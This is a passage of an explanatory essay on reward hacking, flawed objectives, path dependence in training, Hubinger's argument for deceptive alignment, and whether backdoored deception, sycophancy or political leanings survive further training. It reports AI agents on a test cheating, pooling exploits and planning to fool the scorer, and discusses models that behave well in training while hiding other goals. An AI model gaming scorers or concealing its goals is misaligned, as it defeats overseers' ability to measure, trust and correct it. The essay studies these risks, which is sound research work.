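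The test's designers had unintentionally given impossible tasks to many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat. Those agents could get a high score only by cheating. The agents also shared what they learned and reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. The incident fits the argument well because the search was large and effective, honest work could not raise the score on the impossible tasks, and much of the effort was directed at the scorer.

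The incident is weaker evidence of how training produced this behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose staff helped investigate, notes that the investigation covered only a few days in July and left out earlier incidents during training. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so that model's high cheating rate alone can't explain the attack. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record such incidents and investigate how the motives behind them arose.

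### From a flawed score to a catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a flawed objective would lead to disaster. They study objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them. Such objectives are attractive because designers can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

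Their starting point is that incompetent systems are usually safe. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over and lies still. An extremely capable robot that maximised some arbitrary function of its camera images could do enormous damage, because the highest-scoring images might require a world very unlike ours. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold v, which lies between these two cases. They then prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain to stay above the threshold:

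bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))]

Here p is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. ε is close to the value we would expect if the system maximised an arbitrary objective. The requirement grows as p shrinks because many good outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

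For v = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the expression in brackets is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so collecting them would take at least 4 billion comparisons, more than 10,000 times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher, because describing one outcome in full could take terabytes.

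The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. That is too pessimistic, because people who dislike one kind of blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement could remain huge, but this depends on the groups also being hard to reach. Reward models have another source of information besides comparisons, because they usually start as language models trained on vast amounts of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people want.

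The theorem concerns a system that fully maximises a fixed objective. Developers usually stop training long before that point, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether the resulting models behave as if they were maximising anything. They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a little information about people's preferences allows some objective to do better than uninformed behaviour, as long as the system's capabilities are limited enough. Some optimisation of a flawed objective can therefore be useful even where unlimited optimisation would be disastrous.

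### Correcting the score and stopping early

Better search also finds better options when the objective is good. In the example without the bug, testing a million options instead of 100 nearly doubled the winner's true quality. Greater capability can also make the score more accurate. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had lower values of β, so quality fell more slowly as optimisation continued. Whether the danger grows therefore depends on whether scoring improves as fast as search.

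One remedy is to collect new human judgments during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would change their formula to

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The gain at the peak of the original curve is βd, so three rounds would roughly double it. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, and the benefit can't grow indefinitely as the rounds get shorter. Marklund and colleagues also favour objectives that keep changing as people see what the system does, because their theorem applies only to an objective that designers fix in advance.

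*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* recommends that designers avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. People learn to seek out ice cream because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits, and they wouldn't if it didn't. Similarly, training gives a model no incentive to learn to cheat if cheating never earns a reward. The essay concedes that this isn't easy, because designers don't know exactly what a learned reward function will reward.

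Correcting a flawed objective is even harder if the model can affect what its designers notice. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, and they worked on ways to fool that check, although OpenAI had not implemented it as far as METR knows. A new check can stop a known exploit, but further search may find a way around the check.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. It would be less reassured by a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to hide them. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. Keeping the reasoning out of the score also leaves developers with a separate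 source of evidence about hacking.

Another remedy is to stop before the true score starts to fall. Developers often do this by penalising a model for moving too far from the original. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true score at the same distance from the original, though they warn that other training settings might change this. Stopping early requires an independent measure of quality, because the proxy score can keep rising after the true score has peaked. It also gives up any further improvement that a better objective would have allowed.

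### Whether getting stuck was ever a safeguard

Weaker search may protect designers from a flawed objective by missing shortcuts that stronger search would find. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained networks of different sizes to control a car joining a simulated motorway, with the average speed of all the cars as the score. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road and left it there, which kept the other cars moving quickly.

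Staying put can raise the average speed. If the car joins and all 20 cars slow to 27 metres per second, the average is 27. If it stays put and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5. The score had this flaw from the beginning, but only the larger networks exploited it. This doesn't show that the smaller networks were stuck in a local optimum, since they may have been unable to represent the strategy.

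The plateaus of reinforcement learning can offer similar protection. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a model usually needed about 35 groups of attempts containing a rare winning move to learn it. Suppose training uses 5,500 groups of 64 attempts, and a model tries a particular hack once in a million attempts. We would expect only 0.35 groups to contain the hack, so the model almost certainly won't learn it. If a more capable model tries the hack once in 1,000 attempts, about 340 groups will contain it, far more than the 35 or so needed in the puzzle experiments.

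This protection can disappear with little warning. If the model came to try the hack once in 100,000 attempts, ten times as often as at first, only three or four groups would contain it, and training would look much the same. The plateau also keeps the model from learning intended solutions that are equally rare, so developers have good reason to remove it by using larger groups, easier starting tasks and rewards for partial progress. Each of these can also make hacks easier to learn.

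Weak search does not protect against shortcuts that are easy to find. If one in ten options exploits a flaw, a random sample of only ten will include at least one of them 65% of the time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing an answer's quality from its length.

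Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a different way a limited search may have helped. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another supplement to their book, they argue that the human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. The simplest way for natural selection to make people who seemed like good friends was often to make people who really were good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly, so it could store a huge number of ways to appear friendly without producing anything like friendship.

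They admit that biologists don't yet have a full theory of how these human traits evolved, so this explanation is partly a guess. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* rejects such comparisons with evolution altogether. It argues that evolution could shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuits, while gradient descent acts directly on what a model values. On that view, this direct influence gives designers more control over the result, provided they reward the right behaviour.

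## Whether training can get stuck with unwanted goals

In reward hacking, a model scores well without doing what its designers want, and they can sometimes detect this and correct the score. It is harder to correct a model that does exactly what they want throughout training, but for reasons that would lead it to act differently later. Its loss is already low, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

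### Different solutions with the same training loss

Suppose a network learns to distinguish pictures of blue objects of one shape from pictures of red objects of another shape. Its training loss is the same whether it uses colour, shape or a mixture of both. Only pictures with the colours swapped reveal which it uses. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, borrows this example from his colleague Ajeya Cotra in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, and reports that networks consistently use colour.

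We can reproduce the problem with two parameters, a and b. Suppose the output is a × shape + b × colour, where shape, colour and the correct output are all 1 for the first class and all −1 for the second. The loss is then (a + b − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line a + b = 1. Each step of gradient descent changes a and b by the same amount, so a run that starts at a = 0, b = 0.8 ends at a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and relies mostly on colour, while one that starts at a = 0.8, b = 0 relies mostly on shape. For a picture from the first class with its colour swapped, the first run gives −0.8, which is wrong, and the second gives 0.8. Training is called path dependent when its result depends on the starting point and the order of the steps.

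The problem can remain even without path dependence. Suppose colour is a stronger signal, with values of 3 and −3, and training adds a tiny penalty for large parameters. Every run now ends near a = 0.1, b = 0.3, wherever it starts. Colour contributes 0.9 of the output and shape 0.1, so every run gets the swapped pictures wrong.

A path of zero loss connects the solutions that use colour to those that use shape, so no barrier traps any of these runs. But because the loss is flat along that path, nothing in the training data pushes the parameters towards the solutions that use shape.

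### Deceptive alignment if the path matters

Hubinger applies this reasoning to goals. He worries about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. He compares three types of model, all of which fully understand what their designers want and behave identically in training.

| Type of model | Why it behaves well in training | Main obstacle to training producing it |
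|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | It has to learn the whole goal very accurately |
| Corrigibly aligned | Its goal is to find out what its designers want and do it | It has to identify exactly whose wishes count, and how |
| Deceptively aligned | It has another long-term goal, which good behaviour will help it reach later | It needs extra computation to plan its behaviour |

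If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things decides which type it becomes. Hubinger describes the route to deception as follows:

1. The model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent played a video game in which a gold coin always lay at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.
2. The model also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. It then understands what its designers want better than its substitute goals reflect.
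3. Gradient descent can improve the score by connecting this understanding to the model's behaviour. It could build a pointer to the designers' wishes, but an accurate pointer takes many corrections. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, which fails if the first thing it sees is a person.
4. A shorter route is to turn the substitute goals into long-term ones. A model that wants gold coins for ever, and knows that it is in training, can work out that it should do whatever training rewards until it is free to collect coins.

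After step 4, the model behaves equally well whether its goal is to get coins, stamps or paperclips, so gradient descent no longer corrects the goal and training is stuck on a plateau. A model that acquired the intended goal before it understood its training would be just as stable, because becoming deceptive wouldn't improve its score. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely if the intended goal is complicated.

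He also doubts that developers could fix a deceptive model by catching it and training it to stop, because replacing its goal would take a large change, while a small change could make it more cautious about when to act. He therefore recommends looking inside models early in training, before they have any reason to hide their goals.

David Wheaton is far more optimistic in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He assumes that developers will pretrain a model on text and then use human feedback to teach it to follow directions within ethical limits. Pretraining could give the model a good understanding of what people want before it has any long-term goals, so it would have less to gain from deception. Hubinger guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective, but he is less confident about models then trained on human feedback.

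### Deceptive alignment if the path does not matter

The argument for the case of low path dependence assumes that training can reach every solution with minimal loss without getting trapped, and that it ends at the simplest one. Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All three types of model need much the same knowledge and planning, so which is simplest depends on the goal. An internally aligned model has to store the intended goal in full, while a deceptive one can store any simple long-term goal and work out from it how to behave in training.

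If each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its probability, a goal that takes 30 more bits is about a billion times less likely. Hubinger thinks that developers could probably overcome a disadvantage of 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one, but that 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know which figure is closer to the truth.

The difference could be small. To imitate a model that shares its designers' wishes, a deceptive model also has to find those wishes in its knowledge of the world. If a corrigible model's knowledge already includes an accurate description of them, it needs only a short pointer to that description.

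Training that favours fast computation would also make deception less likely, because a deceptive model needs extra computation to get from its own goal to good behaviour. Hubinger doubts that this will prevent deception. Developers build larger models because extra computation improves the results, and he cites experiments in which the smallest networks that fitted their training data did worst on new data.

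He leans slightly towards low path dependence but expects deception by default in both cases. He calls his account a simplified story and expects real models to be a mixture. The talk describes no experiment in which ordinary training produced a deceptive model, so the case for deception depends on how plausible each step is.

### How much the path matters in practice

The evidence on path dependence is mixed. In its favour, Hubinger mentions experiments in which researchers trained several copies of BERT on the same data, and some copies behaved very differently on new kinds of sentence. Against it, he cites networks that learn arithmetic by first memorising examples and much later settling on an exact method. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) changed only the order of the training data and found that language models passed through the same broad phases, though they spent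 different amounts of time in each. This suggests data order matters less than one might fear, but two models could go through the same phases and still have different goals.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that earlier training can affect how a language model responds to later training, even when ordinary tests miss the difference beforehand. The team took six copies of a one-billion-parameter model already trained on 49 billion tokens, trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, and then fine-tuned all six identically. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on safety texts refused harmful requests no more often than the copy trained on ordinary web pages. The team then trained both on the same 60,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web copy and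 24.0 for the safety copy.

The safety texts had this effect only if they came last. The effect also nearly disappeared when 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of the model's earlier training, so it may not matter much for the largest models. But the experiment shows that two models can pass the same tests and still respond differently to further training.

### Whether human evolution is a guide to AI goals

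Evolution has produced one general intelligence, so both sides of this debate look to it for evidence. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Soares has argued from this that a system can do well on an objective throughout training without adopting that objective as its own goal.

Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, the number of copies of their genes. He estimates that this number is more than 10,000 times what one would expect for a typical great ape species. If intelligent species usually stopped reproducing, he would expect to find ruins left by those that did. He concedes that this evidence is biased, since we couldn't belong to a species that had died out.

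Commenters on Cannell's essay object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the size of the population. A gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring than their neighbours can take over even if it leaves everyone with 2% fewer offspring. One commenter adds that the people with the most choice over how many children to have tend to have fewer.

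Cannell's measure is more relevant to designers who care only about results. But reliable contraception is recent, so human history provides little evidence about what happens once a capable system can easily achieve its goals without serving the original objective. Selection may correct the fall in births by favouring people who want more children, but this would take many generations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI systems are unlikely to acquire human-like values. They doubt that evolution would produce such values again if it restarted from jellyfish, since it has also produced animals like lions, which routinely kill other lions' cubs. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that gradient descent "casts a far, far wider net", because it doesn't have to fit what it learns into a small genome. They don't think training on human writing solves the problem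 either, since a model can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk.

A wider range of possible solutions also includes more solutions that designers would accept, so the width alone isn't enough to predict which kind training will find. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is also in some tension with Hubinger's argument for low path dependence. They expect less honesty from gradient descent partly because it favours simple solutions less sharply than evolution does, whereas Hubinger expects deception because training favours simple solutions strongly. For both to be right, genuine honesty would have to be a simple solution for a genome but a comparatively complicated one for a neural network.

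Quintin Pope's objection, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, is that training acts on a model's values more directly than evolution acted on ours, as discussed in the previous section. Developers also have several controls that evolution lacked. If a model starts to do something harmful, they can add thousands of examples that discourage it and retrain the model, whereas an animal breeder would have to wait many generations for suitable mutations. They can also combine lessons from many attempts in a single model, search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and read the model's written reasoning.

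Sceptics reply that repeating a crude process faster doesn't make it precise. Developers still can't check which goals they have given a model, and a correction may teach it something other than what the developers intended.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that the more closely intelligent agents direct selection, the less Darwinian it is. They see AI development as closer to domestication than to natural selection, so developers can select for obedience much as people did with dogs. They would be more worried about AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision. But breeders can select only for behaviour they see, so domestication doesn't solve the problem of a model that behaves well for the wrong reasons.

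### Whether further training removes a learned mechanism

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether fine-tuning would remove an unwanted shortcut from a network. They added a small box to 60% of the photographs in a training set with ten categories, and the position of the box indicated the category. They trained a network on this set, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 photographs without boxes. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a method designed to remove the shortcut. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if it matches the category that the box indicates.

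| Test photographs | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning | Correct after targeted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the right place | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box in the right place, but a photograph of something else | 83.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network did well on clean photographs but still followed the box when one was present. After targeted fine-tuning, it ignored the box, and its score in the last row was close to chance.

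The two-parameter model shows how this can happen. At a = 0.1, b = 0.9, training on pictures without colour raises a to 1 but leaves b at 0.9, because b has no effect on those pictures. Training on pictures with swapped colours instead moves the model to a = 1, b = 0. Training on data that lack the unwanted cue doesn't remove a mechanism that uses it. Removing the mechanism requires data on which it gives the wrong answer, or a training method that targets it in some other way.

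Lubana and colleagues found curved paths of low loss between networks that used the box and networks that didn't, so the shortcut persisted even though training could have removed it without raising the loss much. Ordinary fine-tuning with a large learning rate could also remove the shortcut, but would likely damage much of what the network had learned. The targeted method requires developers to know which cue they want to remove and to have examples with and without it, so they couldn't use it on a goal they hadn't noticed.

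In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to deceive only when a trigger was present. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that this behaviour survived all the standard safety training the researchers tried, and that training against it taught the models to conceal it better. If a trigger never appears in the safety training, the behaviour it sets off doesn't affect the loss, so gradient descent has no slope to follow that would remove it. The researchers trained the deception in deliberately, so their result is evidence that such behaviour can last, but not that ordinary training produces it.

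### How the training method affects what persists

Ordinary biases can be much easier to remove. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an eight-billion-parameter language model a political leaning by training it on survey answers. They used 200 questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers. They then retrained the model on various mixtures of the two groups' answers to see which would restore an even balance.

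| Method in the final stage | Mixture needed to restore balance |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers | Between 40% and 60% from each party, whatever the original leaning |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises a chosen answer above a rejected one | For strong leanings, a clear majority from the opposing party |
| Sequences that include reinforcement learning on groups of attempts | For some strong leanings, no mixture worked |

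The failures of reinforcement learning probably come from the plateau described earlier, because a model that always gives the Republican answer never produces the other one. Supervised fine-tuning supplies that other answer directly, so a leaning that seems permanent under one training method can disappear under another.

Earlier training affected how easily a model's political leaning could be overridden, even after later training had changed its answers. Liu and colleagues compared models that all leaned Republican after two stages of training. Attempts to override the leaning without changing the parameters succeeded 10% of the time if the model had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% of the time if it had already leaned Republican. These were multiple-choice opinions, and the final training covered the same questions in different words, so removing a goal that affects many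 kinds of behaviour could be much harder.

Training meant to improve a model can make an unwanted trait more stable. Consistency training rewards a model for consistent answers, whether or not they are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that this reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A model that always flatters is already consistent, so the training does not correct it. The researchers had deliberately given the models these faults, and faults that arise naturally may respond differently.

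### Automated attempts to remove ten alignment failures

The broadest recent test is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked mainly on models with two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Methods couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the team rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

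For each problem, the agents tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect result on two tests but did nothing on a third scored zero. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a test the agents hadn't seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

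About 74% of the methods used answers that the target model had written itself. The small models could evidently already behave better some of the time, and training made them do so more often. This resembles what reinforcement learning does for problem solving, and it suggests that these failures persisted because the models hadn't been trained against them.

The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a combined alignment measure, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

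These results are evidence against the idea that bad behaviour is generally hard to train away once developers can measure it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The improvements may not last, since both copies in Lu and colleagues' experiment lost much of their tendency to refuse harmful requests during later training.

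The tests also can't show whether a model has the kind of hidden goal Hubinger describes, because such a model would try to pass them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no reliable test of success. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers might trust a model that still has unwanted goals.
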